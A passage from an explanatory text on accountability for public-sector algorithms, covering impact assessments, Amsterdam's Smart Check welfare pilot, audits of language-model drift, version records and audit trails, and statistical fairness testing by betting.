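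The number of cases matters. If only 50 single parents had applied, a rate of 10 per cent would have meant five people. With a true rate of 6 per cent, five or more would occur by chance about 18 times in 100. The city would then have to record that the trial could not answer the question, and choose between a longer trial and none.

### Impact assessments that the law requires

Most official algorithmic impact assessments are questionnaires. Officials describe the decision, the data, the people affected and the safeguards, and their answers determine what they must do before using the system. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which covers most federal departments, works this way. Its questionnaire produces a score that places the system in one of four levels, from effects that are reversible and brief to effects that are irreversible and perpetual. Higher levels bring stricter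 duties, and at the top two a human must make the final decision. The levels follow Collingridge's reasoning fairly closely, since the effects that are hardest to undo require the most caution.

A Canadian department must complete the assessment and publish the results before the system goes into production. It must also review and update them on a schedule and when the system's functionality or scope changes. The schedule helps because departments can disagree about what counts as a change. An official might regard annual retraining as routine maintenance, but a fixed date would still trigger a review. However, the department sets the interval and answers the questions about itself. The questionnaire includes a question about whom the department has consulted but doesn't require it to consult the people affected.

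Article 27 of the EU AI Act will require public bodies and some private organisations to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use certain high-risk systems. These deployers must describe how they will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups it is likely to affect, the risks to those groups, and the human oversight. They must also describe what they will do if the risks occur, including how people can complain. This last requirement is the closest the article comes to a stopping condition.

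Article 27 has weaker requirements for updating than the Canadian directive. The duty to assess applies to the first use, and the deployer must update the information if it considers that something on the list has changed or is out of date, with no fixed date for doing so. A city would presumably notice that its description no longer fits if it started sending twice as many people for checks, but it might never consider the question if its provider retrained the model without telling it. The Act mentions involving representatives of affected groups only in a recital, an explanatory passage, as something deployers could do where appropriate.

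Neither text can make an official measure anything carefully, and the city that used Avola had completed its rights assessment without counting errors.

### Smart Check, from plan to pilot

Amsterdam was more careful. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry for Smart Check lists a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment and an AI impact assessment, among others. The city also had testable expectations. It wanted to investigate fewer applicants and find errors in a larger share of those it did investigate. According to the Pulitzer Center, one internal document projected that each year the model would keep up to about 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million.

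The city's motive was partly to spare people trouble. More than half of its investigations of applications found nothing wrong. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser and former fraud investigator, told the journalists that this could mean the city had "wrongly harassed people".

The Participation Council discussed the plan with the city at three meetings. One member, Anke van der Vliet, recalled wanting to know whether the model would be to her advantage or disadvantage. According to openresearch.amsterdam's account of the project, the council objected in its March 2022 advice that treating age as a sign of risk was discriminatory, that processing so much personal data to find a small percentage of irregularities was disproportionate (the council's letter put fraud at around 3 per cent of applications), and that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic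 control.

The city answered the objection about age by changing the model. It also took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly. But the objections about proportionality and democratic control were to having any model at all, so no choice of variables could answer them. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed and thought there was "too much emotion" in the group. He may have been right about the outcome, but a panel that can only suggest improvements has no way to put on record that it rejects the model and why.

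Meanwhile, the city tested the first model for bias by running it on past applications in May 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged applications, without any consequences for the applicants. The direction of the bias depended on the measure. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model wrongly flagged 17.68 per cent of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.70 per cent of all Dutch ones, which suggests bias against non-Dutch applicants. Among the people it flagged, however, it was wrong about 33.33 per cent of the non-Dutch and 39.60 per cent of the Dutch, which suggests bias against Dutch applicants.

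The model flagged 53.04 per cent of non-Dutch applicants and 34.58 per cent of Dutch ones. Each flag on a non-Dutch applicant was more likely to be justified, but the model flagged non-Dutch applicants so much more often that a larger share of them was wrongly flagged. This can happen because the share of a group wrongly flagged equals the share flagged multiplied by the share of those flags that are wrong.

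The city chose to equalise the share of people wrongly flagged in each group because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That is a defensible choice about values. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, told the journalists that questions such as "What is bias?" belong to politics and ethics and do not fit in a checkbox.

The city reweighted the training data to close the gap. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less. It did the reverse among the other cases. The table shows who was more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage.

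| Stage | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch applicants | Women |
| First model, past applications | Non-Dutch applicants, by 30 per cent; non-Western almost twice as often as Western | Men, by 14 per cent |
| Reweighted model, past applications | Almost no difference | Men, with little change |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch applicants | Women, by 22 per cent |

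Reweighting widened disparities that the city's chosen measure didn't show. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. Full-time parents were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and that difference grew too. The city had not looked at whether applicants had children. Lighthouse Reports describes such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed when groups differ in how often they deserve investigation. This is slightly too strong, since a much more accurate model could narrow several gaps at once, but reweighting the same data does not produce one.

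The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and Deloitte all approved the project, but Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, did not. He wrote to officials that equal treatment of migrants overall could hide unequal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to detect. They would be hard to detect because each further division leaves fewer people in each group to count, as the sample sizes in the invented trial show.

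### Why the city stopped

The live pilot began in April 2023. Applicants learned about the model from the application form and could refuse to let it process their data. At first a caseworker reviewed the same applications as the model, but from June to August the model replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. Over the pilot, Smart Check labelled 408 of 1,582 applications as worth investigating, roughly one in four.

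Accounts of its performance conflict. The city reported on openresearch.amsterdam that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports found that the number of investigations mostly rose, while the chance that an investigation would find something barely changed. More published detail supports the journalists' conclusion, and the city's comparison with the old method is weak for the months when the old method was not running. But the journalists relied on totals the city had calculated for them, and the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier analysis. On either account, the city could not rule out discrimination.

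In early November, De Zwart advised ending the project. He argued that it carried an inevitable risk of automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. De Koning's team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. Groot Wassink stopped the project later that month because the city could not be certain of meeting its condition that the model should not discriminate unintentionally. After a technical session for councillors, the city council endorsed the decision on 17 April 2024.

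No trial could have met that condition, because a finite number of applications never proves the absence of discrimination. A maximum gap and a minimum number of cases, agreed beforehand, would have given the team a test it could pass or fail. The city also did not apply the condition to its caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, said that stopping was also a decision to return to a process with its own biases. A provisional assessment should therefore record what is known about the process the model would replace as well as the model.

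Smart Check offers some support to both sides of the dispute about premature deployment. The city limited the trial, examined the results and stopped, which is how a provisional assessment is supposed to work. But it could have found one of the faults without involving anyone. A silent run on incoming applications would have shown that the model flagged far more people than caseworkers had, since counting flags requires no investigation.

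The case also supports the complaint about consultation without power. According to openresearch.amsterdam, citizen participation played a "crucial role" in the project's development, and the variables that the city removed are evidence of this. But the project continued for 20 months after the Participation Council advised ending it. An obvious remedy is to give such a panel the right to force a council vote before a live trial. One case cannot show that this would lead to better decisions, but it would have brought the matter to Amsterdam's councillors a year before they heard of it.

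### What happened to the Participation Council

By the time councillors voted on Smart Check, the Participation Council no longer existed. The city had decided to abolish it on 24 January 2024, citing an evaluation that found it was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The decision does not mention Smart Check, and there is no evidence of a connection. The city promised to consult organisations representing benefit recipients in the meantime, but the Participation Council, which had recorded its objections before the trial, could not compare them with the results.

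A successor council followed a year later. Under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), it can comment on the preparation, implementation and evaluation of policy, which would cover every stage of an assessment cycle. The council has six weeks to give requested advice, with one extension of up to four weeks. The city must expressly weigh advice that arrives on time, but may ignore requested advice that arrives late. The old council spent about six months on Smart Check, so under these rules the city could have disregarded its advice if the deadline had run from the first presentation. However, the new council may also give unrequested advice.

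To reduce the burden on members, the ordinance requires city staff to explain policy questions, keep minutes, handle the administration and draft documents as the members wish. According to the explanatory notes, experience with the earlier council prompted this help. Members receive an expense allowance capped at the Dutch tax limit for volunteers, so the work remains essentially unpaid. The city is to evaluate the arrangement after its first year. Until there are results, there is better evidence that participation is tiring than that staff support is enough to fix the problem.

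In October 2025, Gemeente Amsterdam amended the rules so that benefit recipients or representatives of their organisations hold at least six of a maximum of twelve seats. Six professional advocates would meet this requirement, even if no member currently depended on benefits. Former members of either council cannot join, which brings in new people but excludes those who remember what the city promised about Smart Check.

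Anyone checking those promises would need an accurate public record. The city last changed Smart Check's register entry in September 2025. The entry gives the system's status as "out of use" but still lists more equal treatment and fewer unnecessary investigations among the model's advantages, as it did before the pilot.

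## Records that show which version was assessed

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers who use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit, and each result counts as evidence for up to a year. In an audit, someone other than a system's maker measures its behaviour against a stated standard. Relying on the result for a year makes sense only if the system's behaviour changes little over that time. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) checked whether this holds for language models that organisations use through a provider, by repeating one audit over 13 months with 248,400 calls to the models.

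### The same audit a year later

In each call, a model received a short pitch for a start-up and a profile of its founder, and had to decide whether to invest and how much. In the main comparison, the start-up was always the same language-learning tool, and only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. Half the profiles named an elite university (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) and half a less prestigious one (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology). The 36 names and six universities made 216 profiles, and a full run used each 25 times.

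Facchini first audited one model each from OpenAI, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek in September 2025. A year later, Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and the hosting company Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek's from the service Facchini had used. Only OpenAI still offered its model, GPT-4.1, under the same dated name, so Facchini could re-audit it with the same prompts.

In 2025, GPT-4.1 had given founders from elite universities €16,950 more than other founders on average. In 2026 the gap was €12,966. Facchini reports such gaps as Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the individual amounts vary:

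*d* = (average for elite founders − average for other founders) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation in 2025 was roughly €36,000, so *d* was 0.47. In 2026, *d* was 0.37. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect.

The effect size *d*, which is the gap divided by the standard deviation, can mislead on its own. Mistral's 2025 model had a gap of €24,084 and a standard deviation of about €106,000, so *d* was 0.23. Its successor had a smaller gap, €19,691, but its amounts varied so much less that *d* rose to 0.51. The effect more than doubled when measured by *d* but shrank when measured in euros, so an audit record should include the averages and the spread as well as *d*.

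The direction of the effect was much more stable than its size. It was positive in all 16 runs of the language-learning pitch, across models from five providers, but *d* ranged from 0.17 to 0.88. In October 2026 Facchini also tried six models on six different pitches and found the effect in 33 of the 36 combinations. The three exceptions all involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The study uses this preference because it is large enough to follow over time. Facchini does not argue that it is unfair, since an elite degree might be relevant to an investor.

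The effect could also move to a different part of the decision. Among founders who got funding, DeepSeek's 2025 model gave those from elite universities €30,435 more than the others, and its 2026 successor gave them only €9,403 more. But the gap between the two groups in the share who got any funding grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who compared only the amounts again would have recorded an improvement.

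The evidence that GPT-4.1 changed is weaker than the evidence that the other three models became unavailable. Facchini tracked nine effects in GPT-4.1, including those of the founder's gender and origin. A joint test of all nine found a change (p = 0.005, meaning that a shift this large would occur by chance about five times in 1,000 if nothing had changed). But no single effect remained significant under the strictest correction, which accounts for the number of effects tested and treats the 36 names, rather than the thousands of calls, as the independent observations. The fall from 0.47 to 0.37 could therefore be chance, although another run five weeks after the second gave 0.38, which suggests that the figure doesn't usually move so much.

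Over the same five weeks, *d* for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88, and that change did remain significant after the correction. But Facchini repeated each model's run only once, so could not estimate how much a model normally varies between runs.

Nobody outside OpenAI can say why GPT-4.1's results changed. Facchini distinguishes version drift, a change in what a model returns while its name still refers to the same model, from product drift, the replacement, redirection or retirement of the model behind a name. A new safety filter (version drift) and a secret substitution (product drift) could produce the same outputs. The study's 2025 responses also did not include the name of the model that produced them, so the evidence that they came from GPT-4.1 is the code Facchini ran at the time.

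Unannounced changes in language models were already known. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou queried GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023 and found that the models' handling of mathematics, sensitive questions and code had changed substantially. Their study is now mostly of historical interest as an early demonstration that a served model can change within months. Facchini was more concerned with how such changes affect results that people already rely on.

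### Evidence anchoring

Under Facchini's theory of evidence anchoring, how long an audit result stays useful depends on whether the measured property belongs to one model or to a whole class of models, and on who controls changes to the model. If a fault exists only in software that a city runs itself, the city knows when it has replaced that software and needs a new test. The preference for elite universities seems to belong to language models as a class, probably because developers train them on similar data, and each provider decides when to replace its model. When a provider does, the preference persists, but the old measurement no longer describes the model in use.

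Facchini formed this theory after collecting the first two waves of data, and presents those results as consistent with it, not as confirmation of it. The study also covers only one of the theory's four cases, a property of the whole class in models that a provider controls. The theory helps identify what an audit result refers to, but it needs to be tested on data collected after it was formed, preferably on a different kind of decision.

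One of the two remedies the theory suggests is for auditors to test a whole class of models, such as a provider's successive versions, instead of a single model. This works better for raising suspicion about a new version than for clearing it. If every earlier version of the benefits model wrongly flagged single parents more often than other applicants, the council has good reason to expect the same of the next one until a test shows otherwise. But the council can't assume that the next version will treat both groups alike just because the earlier ones did, since retraining can introduce a disparity. The council also needs to know how large any disparity is, and in Facchini's study the size varied greatly between models even though the direction did not.

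The other remedy is to give the organisation that must answer for a system more control over changes to it. The provider would have to announce changes, keep fixed versions available and identify the version behind each response. Facchini reviewed the public documents of six companies in October 2026 and found little of this in their contracts. None guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same. Notice periods ranged from none to six months and were in web documentation that the companies could edit.

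In the two cases where Facchini could compare the promised notice period with the actual one, the company gave less notice than it had promised. Mistral gave three months' notice instead of six before retiring its 2025 model, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.1. OpenAI's policy permits shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason. A large customer may be able to negotiate better terms than the public ones, and a city that buys a benefits model should try to do so.

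A city that runs its own model, as Amsterdam did, decides when the model changes, so none of this applies to it. But it still has to keep the old versions so that an auditor can test the one that scored a particular applicant.

### Names and versions

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) define a silent update as a change that materially affects a system's behaviour but is not publicly disclosed. To find out whether outsiders could connect a published safety evaluation to the model they were using, they scored nine companies that develop and serve language models.

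Their scorecard separates product-line names from snapshot identifiers, each of which denotes one fixed version. Providers also use aliases, which are names they can redirect to newer models. Over 19 months, DeepSeek used the alias "deepseek-chat" for ten successive documented releases. Providers may redirect even numbered names. According to Facchini, Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash on 8 October 2026, and disclosed this in its changelog but not in the model's responses.

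| What the provider does | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Uses dated or otherwise versioned names | 9 |
| Publishes numerical results of safety tests | 7 |
| Documents a way to request one fixed version | 5 |
| Publishes which version each alias currently denotes | 2 |
| Names the exact version that it evaluated | 1, partly |
| Lets outsiders match a response to the evaluation of the version that produced it | 0 |

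Most of the nine had published safety results, so the main weakness was in connecting those results to a version. OpenAI's 40-page safety document for GPT-5, for example, gave results for models called "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". But developers request dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the document did not specify which of these OpenAI had tested.

Anthropic was the partial exception. It stated that it had evaluated the final released version of Claude Opus 4.7, and it offered that version under a fixed name. But some of the dangerous-capability scores it reported were the highest among several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Reporting the highest score is sensible for a company that wants to know how dangerous a model could be, but that score doesn't describe the version customers use.

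One person scored the companies, and a co-author checked whether the evidence justified the scores but did not score the companies independently. The scores measure only what outsiders could see. A provider with a zero may keep excellent internal records, but a city or regulator that never sees them cannot use them.

A version name on every response would help an honest provider's customers notice changes, but it would be weak evidence, because the company that could swap the model also writes the label. The label can also stay the same when other parts of the system change. Claude Fable 5.1's responses carried the same version name in both of Facchini's runs, although the results differed.

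### Content hashes

A content hash is a short string of characters computed from a file of any size, and it identifies the file more reliably than an ordinary name does. Changing even one character of the file changes the string, and if the hash function is well designed, nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. An auditor who records the hash of a tested model can later compare it with the hash of another copy to check whether the two are identical.

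Replicate, a company that hosts models for other developers, already identifies each deployment by a content hash and keeps older ones available, so an evaluator can return to the version they tested. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent at any other provider or host in their sample. They conclude that the obstacle is not technical. That seems right for the basic mechanism, although keeping every large model available indefinitely would be expensive.

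However, if the evaluator never gets a copy of the model, the hash is another label they have to take on trust. They can see that the host has reported the same string as last year, but not which file is running on its servers. A city could reduce this problem by requiring the provider to deposit a copy of each version with an independent custodian, who would compute the hash. The custodian could then show which file the provider deposited, but not which one scored an application.

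With a simple model, the city could also keep the scores that the January version gave to 200 invented applications, submit the same applications every week and compare the results. A different score would show that something in the system had changed. If every score stayed the same, a secret replacement would be unlikely but still possible, because a new model might differ only on other kinds of applications. The check is harder with a chatbot, whose answers can vary even when nobody has changed it.

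A hash also covers only the file used to compute it. If a provider hashes the model but not its safety filter, it can change the filter without changing the hash. Companies that host the same model can run it at different numerical precisions, which can affect its behaviour. Together AI discloses the precision at which it serves one of OpenAI's open models, but Groq does not. A hash of a benefits model would not cover the cut-off score or the rule on payments during a check, so the city has to record those separately. Even a matching hash would not show that the January version was any good, or that its results still applied after the applicants had changed.

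### Reward Reports

To learn from an earlier assessment, a city also needs to know why it chose a version and what it expected to happen. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) proposes a document that records these reasons and expectations, which developers would revise throughout a system's life. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Gilbert and colleagues argue that an ordinary predictive model raises similar concerns once people act on its predictions and retrain it on the results, so its developers should keep the same kind of record.

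A Reward Report has six sections. In the first, on system details, the developers write who runs the system, when the current objective applies and whom to contact. The second, on the system's purpose, lists the measures the developers are trying to improve, those they only monitor, and known ways the system could fail. For the benefits model, they might try to raise the share of flagged applications that contain an error, while monitoring how many households lose a payment. Keeping the two kinds of measures separate matters because a provider can improve one and make the other worse.

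The third section, the institutional interface, describes whose work the system takes over, whose interests it affects and how people can contest its decisions. The fourth covers the implementation, including where the data come from, how the developers measure things and how often they retrain the system. The fifth, on evaluation, describes the developers' tests, how well those tests predict behaviour in real use and any surprises since launch. The last section, on maintenance, sets the date of the next revision, lists events that would bring it forward and contains a changelog.

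Gilbert and colleagues consider the changelog the main difference from earlier kinds of documentation, such as model cards, which describe a trained model. Each entry explains a change in light of previous reports, so readers can see which assumptions have failed. In an invented example, a central program advises self-driving cars at a California motorway exit on lanes and acceleration to prevent traffic jams. The state transport department, Caltrans, reviews the program with two cities about every six weeks.

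The first entry, from October 2020, describes a system tested only in simulation. The cars start using it in January 2021. By February it is performing worse than the simulation predicted. The engineers conclude that they modelled too short a stretch of road, and extend it from 500 to 800 metres.

In April, officials notice that the system is slowing diesel vehicles near the exit. They begin to monitor diesel traffic but don't change the program, partly because drivers haven't complained. In May, they record significantly fewer diesel vehicles at the exit. In June, residents of a nearby area complain that more diesel vehicles are driving past their homes. The officials review the changelog, work out that the program has been discouraging these vehicles from using the exit, and set up a taskforce.

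In April the officials were reassured because no drivers had complained, but the people who would suffer lived elsewhere and had not yet noticed anything. The changelog later helped the officials connect the complaints with a decision they had made ten weeks earlier, though it had not prevented the mistake. This invented story illustrates what a changelog is for, but it is not evidence that officials would maintain or consult one.

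A report on a real system, Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, was less complete. Gilbert and colleagues wrote it with the designers of the chatbot, which launched in August 2022. Some fields were left empty, including the one on how the designers measured performance. Meta had not disclosed how often it would retrain the model or specified what would lead it to revise the report, and by January 2023 the changelog listed no changes to the chatbot. The report shows that a good template cannot make a company decide in advance what would prompt a revision, but the empty fields were still useful because they gave a regulator a list of questions to ask.

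### Audit trails

A Reward Report depends on its authors being honest and remembering correctly. If the city rewrote an old entry after a scandal, readers might not notice. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a log that would make such a change detectable. The log records technical events, such as training, testing and deployment, and the decisions people made about them.

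Software records most technical events in the log automatically. For example, when an engineer retrains a model, the training program adds the data version, settings and test results. People enter approvals, exceptions to normal rules and formal statements, such as confirmation that a team has completed its tests. Each entry includes the time, the person or program responsible, and identifiers for the model, the dataset and the place where the model is used. When an organisation deploys a new version, the log should link it to the previous version, the reason for the change, an updated evaluation and an explicit approval. The organisation can also set rules for the log, such as requiring an approval before each deployment.

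Each entry's hash depends on the one before it. If *e*ₙ is the content of entry number *n* and *H* is the hash function, then

*h*ₙ = *H*(*e*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

If someone edits entry 12 to change the date of an approval from Friday to Monday, that entry's hash will no longer match the one stored in entry 13. A short program that recalculates the chain will find the mismatch.

The chain alone does not stop a person who controls the whole log from editing entry 12 and recalculating every hash after it, or from deleting the most recent entries without breaking what remains. Ojewale and colleagues suggest digital signatures and outside timestamping services as stronger protection. A city could also email the latest hash to the council's clerk every Friday. Nobody could then rewrite the earlier entries without creating a mismatch with the clerk's copy.

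A log with an intact chain can still contain a statement that was false when entered, and it will not include an event that nobody logged. It also shows the order of events but not whether one caused another. If complaints rose in the week after a new version arrived, the version is an obvious possible cause, but an investigator would have to check whether the city had also sent out more letters that week.

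Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source version of the system, showing that software can produce such a log with little extra code. They did not test it in a working organisation, so there is no evidence yet that officials would fill in the approvals carefully or that investigators would reach better conclusions. Some organisations will have to keep logs anyway, because Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires automatic logging for high-risk systems.

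### A change entry for the benefits model

A city would do well to combine the two approaches. It needs the explanations in a Reward Report to understand changes, and the timestamps and hashes in an audit trail to show that nobody has altered those explanations since they were written. A short entry explaining each change, stored in the audit trail, can serve both purposes.

After the hypothetical trial of the January version, the city suspended the checks and asked the provider to explain the gap for single parents. Suppose the provider then retrains the model and offers a May version. The city's entry might look like this:

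| Field | Change 7, 1 June |
|---|---|
| Versions | May version (hash begins a93b) replaces January version (hash begins 4c1e) |
| What changed | The provider retrained the model and removed the input "number of bank accounts". The cut-off score is unchanged. |
| Reason | The January version wrongly flagged single parents 1.67 times as often as others. |
| Assumption revisited | "It wrongly flags single parents at most 1.25 times as often as others." This failed in the trial. |
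| Test | Silent run on 2,000 applications. Reviewers examined every flagged file without contacting applicants. |
| Result | 61 in 1,000 wrongly flagged (122 of 2,000). Single parents 28 of 400, others 94 of 1,600, a ratio of 1.19 (plausible range 0.8 to 1.8). |
| Not tested | Effects of a check on households; applicants under 21, of whom there were only 31 |
| Procedure | The city now keeps paying during a check. Officers must open the file before they write. |
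| Applicant panel's view | In favour, if the city counts single parents again after three months |
| Approval | Head of income support, 28 May, on the panel's condition |
| Way back | The provider keeps the January version available until 1 December. |
| Next assessment | 1 September |

The May version passes the 1.25 rule, but the result depends on only 28 single parents. The range in brackets shows that the true ratio could be well above the limit. Without that range, an official who read "1.19, passed" the following year might think the problem was solved. The next assessment can combine the new cases with these if the provider has not changed the model again.

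The field for what the city did not test may be the most useful. A silent run sends no letters, so it cannot show whether any household will lose a payment under the new procedure. If applicants report lost payments in July, the city can see from this field that it never tested for them, and won't waste time looking for a result.

Each applicant's file should contain the score, the cut-off and the number of the entry in force when the model scored the application. Any resulting letter should also show the entry number. The recipient can then quote "change 7", for example, to an adviser or an ombudsman, who can look up what the city knew about that version. If the city doesn't record which version scored each application, it may be unable to answer an applicant's question about their own case, even with an accurate history of the model.

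### When records narrow oversight

Keeping such records changes how people work, sometimes for the worse. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) use the title phrase to describe how organisations rearrange their activities to produce records for accountability, and the effects that follow. They surveyed 100 practitioners and found that record-keeping was widespread, that internal and external requirements could conflict, and that some employees resisted the practices imposed on them.

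The idea comes from Philip Agre, who in the 1990s described how organisations restructure work so that computers can track it. Analysts first divide an activity into units and define how the units fit together. Managers then get people to work that way. The organisation installs a system to record the work and uses the records to make further changes. During this process, people begin to adapt their work to the recording system.

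The welfare office could easily go through these stages. In the trial, some officers wrote to applicants without opening the file. To correct this, the city divides the officer's task into opening the file, reading it and writing the letter. Software can record the opening but not the reading, so the city locks the letter template until the officer opens the file. Busy officers learn to open each file for two seconds. At the next assessment, no letters break the rule, but the applicants are no better off.

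This suggests a broader risk that oversight will gradually concentrate on whatever is easy to record, which is a plausible inference from Chappidi and colleagues' account of how record-keeping reshapes work. Facchini's results for DeepSeek show how this could mislead a regulator. If a rule had required an annual figure for the gap in amounts among funded founders, that figure would have been reassuring, even though the larger gap was in who got funded at all.

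A city could keep fewer records by dropping any field that nobody has used in two assessments. Every field takes time to complete, and officials who have to fill in 60 of them will soon start copying last month's answers. But the city still has to record the version, the settings and the date. Without these, nobody can tell which test results apply to an applicant's case, and the city could choose the most flattering ones.

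It would be better to check the log regularly against outside evidence. Each quarter, a reviewer could take 20 random letters, ask the officers why they sent them, and phone the applicants to find out what happened next. The sample would be too small to estimate error rates, but it would probably reveal the two-second habit. If applicants on the panel can propose new fields, the record is also less likely to contain only what the software collects.

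Officers will be more candid in those conversations if managers can't use the log to rank or discipline them. But the same log might help identify an officer who treats people badly, so a reasonable compromise is to allow its use in investigating a specific complaint but not in routine performance reviews. The city should also log identifiers and settings rather than copies of bank statements or case notes, because the log is designed to be permanent and the city may later have to delete personal details.

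Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that audit trails shift some of the work of accountability from outside watchdogs to the organisations that build and run the systems. A provider could keep a complete and accurate trail but show the council only the favourable parts. To prevent this, the city's contract should give the council, the ombudsman and any auditor they appoint the right to read the whole trail, and should require each time they do so to be logged in it.

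## Repeated testing by outside auditors

Suppose the council appoints an auditor to check the May version of the benefits model every month. The auditor compares two groups of applicants, A and B, to find out whether one passes without a check more often than the other. An ordinary statistical test at the 5 per cent level reports a difference 5 per cent of the time when there is none. The council might accept that risk for one test, but the auditor will run twelve in a year. If each test uses new applicants, the chance of at least one false alarm is

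1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46

An even-handed model therefore has almost an even chance of failing at least once in its first year.

Adding each month's cases to the earlier ones and retesting them all does not solve the problem, because anyone who keeps checking an ordinary test as data arrive will eventually get a false alarm (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026, *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*). A hostile auditor could fault any model by testing until a false alarm appeared, and a provider could dismiss a genuine finding by claiming that the auditor had done this.

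The obvious correction is to divide the 5 per cent equally among the tests, which gives each of twelve tests about 0.4 per cent. But the council may not know how long it will use the model, and if the audits have no end date, the shares have to keep shrinking. If the first test gets 2.5 per cent and each later one gets half the share of the one before, the twelfth gets about 0.001 per cent, and only a very large difference would count as statistically significant.

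### Betting that the model is unfair

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, propose an anytime-valid test, whose false-alarm rate stays bounded however often the auditor looks at the data. The auditor starts with an imaginary €1 and bets on pairs of applicants, one from each group. Before seeing a pair's results, the auditor chooses a stake *λ*, which is positive for a bet that group A does better and negative for the opposite bet. If *a* is 1 when the applicant from group A passes without a check and 0 otherwise, and *b* is the same for group B, the wealth after pair *n* is

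*W*ₙ = *W*ₙ₋₁ × (1 + *λ*(*a* − *b*))

When the wealth reaches 1/*α*, where *α* is the highest false-alarm rate the council will accept, the auditor rejects the hypothesis that the model is fair. For *α* = 0.05, the threshold is €20.

In an invented example, 60 per cent of group A and 45 per cent of group B pass without a check, and the auditor always stakes 0.3.

| Result for the pair | Probability | Wealth multiplied by |
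|---|---|---|
| Only the applicant from A passes | 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33 | 1.3 |
| Both pass, or neither does | 0.49 | 1 |
| Only the applicant from B passes | 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18 | 0.7 |

Because the wealth multiplies from pair to pair, its logarithm adds up. The logarithm grows by an average of 0.33 ln 1.3 + 0.18 ln 0.7, or about 0.0224, per pair. It has to reach ln 20, about 3.0, so the auditor needs roughly 134 pairs. An actual audit could take many more or fewer by chance.

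If the groups pass equally often, *a* − *b* averages zero, so each bet leaves the wealth unchanged on average, whatever the stake. Across many audits of fair models, the average wealth therefore stays at €1. If more than one audit in 20 reached €20 and stopped there, those audits alone would push the average above €1, since wealth can never be negative. So at most 5 per cent of fair models can fail, even if the audits never end. This result, called Ville's inequality, requires the auditor to choose each stake before seeing the pair.

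A stake of 0.3 is almost ideal for a gap of 15 percentage points. If 52.5 per cent of group B passed, the gap would be half as large, and the same stake would leave the wealth roughly where it started. A stake of 0.15 would work, but the auditor would need about 525 pairs. This fits Chugg and colleagues' general result that the number of pairs grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap. Since an auditor can't know the gap beforehand, their method starts with a stake of zero and adjusts it after each pair, keeping it between -0.5 and 0.5.

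The basic test is too strict for most real systems, because with enough data it would reject a model over a gap of a tenth of a percentage point. Chugg and colleagues offer a version with a tolerance. The auditor splits the money between two games, one for each direction of unfairness, and subtracts the tolerated gap from the difference in every bet. To reject the model, the auditor must multiply the money in either game by 40 instead of 20. With a tolerance of five percentage points and a stake of 0.2, the auditor in the example would need about 367 pairs. The council should choose the tolerance before the audit, for the same reason it should choose stopping conditions before a trial.

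If the auditor's budget runs out before the wealth reaches €20, the method can decide the result by a single random draw, which seems unsuitable for public oversight. An auditor with €8, for example, would reject fairness with a probability of 40 per cent. The draw makes the test more powerful without breaking the 5 per cent limit, but a provider could reasonably object to losing a contract by chance. The council can leave this step out.

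### Experiments with the betting test

Chugg and colleagues tried the method on data about credit defaults, the US census and health insurance. They used models that treated two groups differently even among people with the same true outcome. The gap was about 0.03 for credit and 0.06 for insurance. (The gap they print for the census, about 1.1, must be a mistake, because two rates can't differ by more than 1.)

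They compared betting with a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels many times to see how often chance produces a gap as large as the observed one. They applied the permutation test to successive batches of data, with and without a correction for repeated testing, and varied the permitted false-alarm rate from 1 to 10 per cent. Without the correction, the permutation test was occasionally faster than betting, but only at settings where it also rejected fair models more than half the time. With the correction, it was slower. Betting stayed within the permitted rate and was almost always the fastest test for a given rate of false alarms.

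Another experiment used a fair model for 400 steps and then switched to an unfair one. Even the corrected permutation test sometimes had a false-alarm rate above 10 per cent, because shuffling the data is valid only if their order doesn't matter. The betting method's false-alarm rate still stayed within its limit, but all the methods took longer to detect the unfairness.

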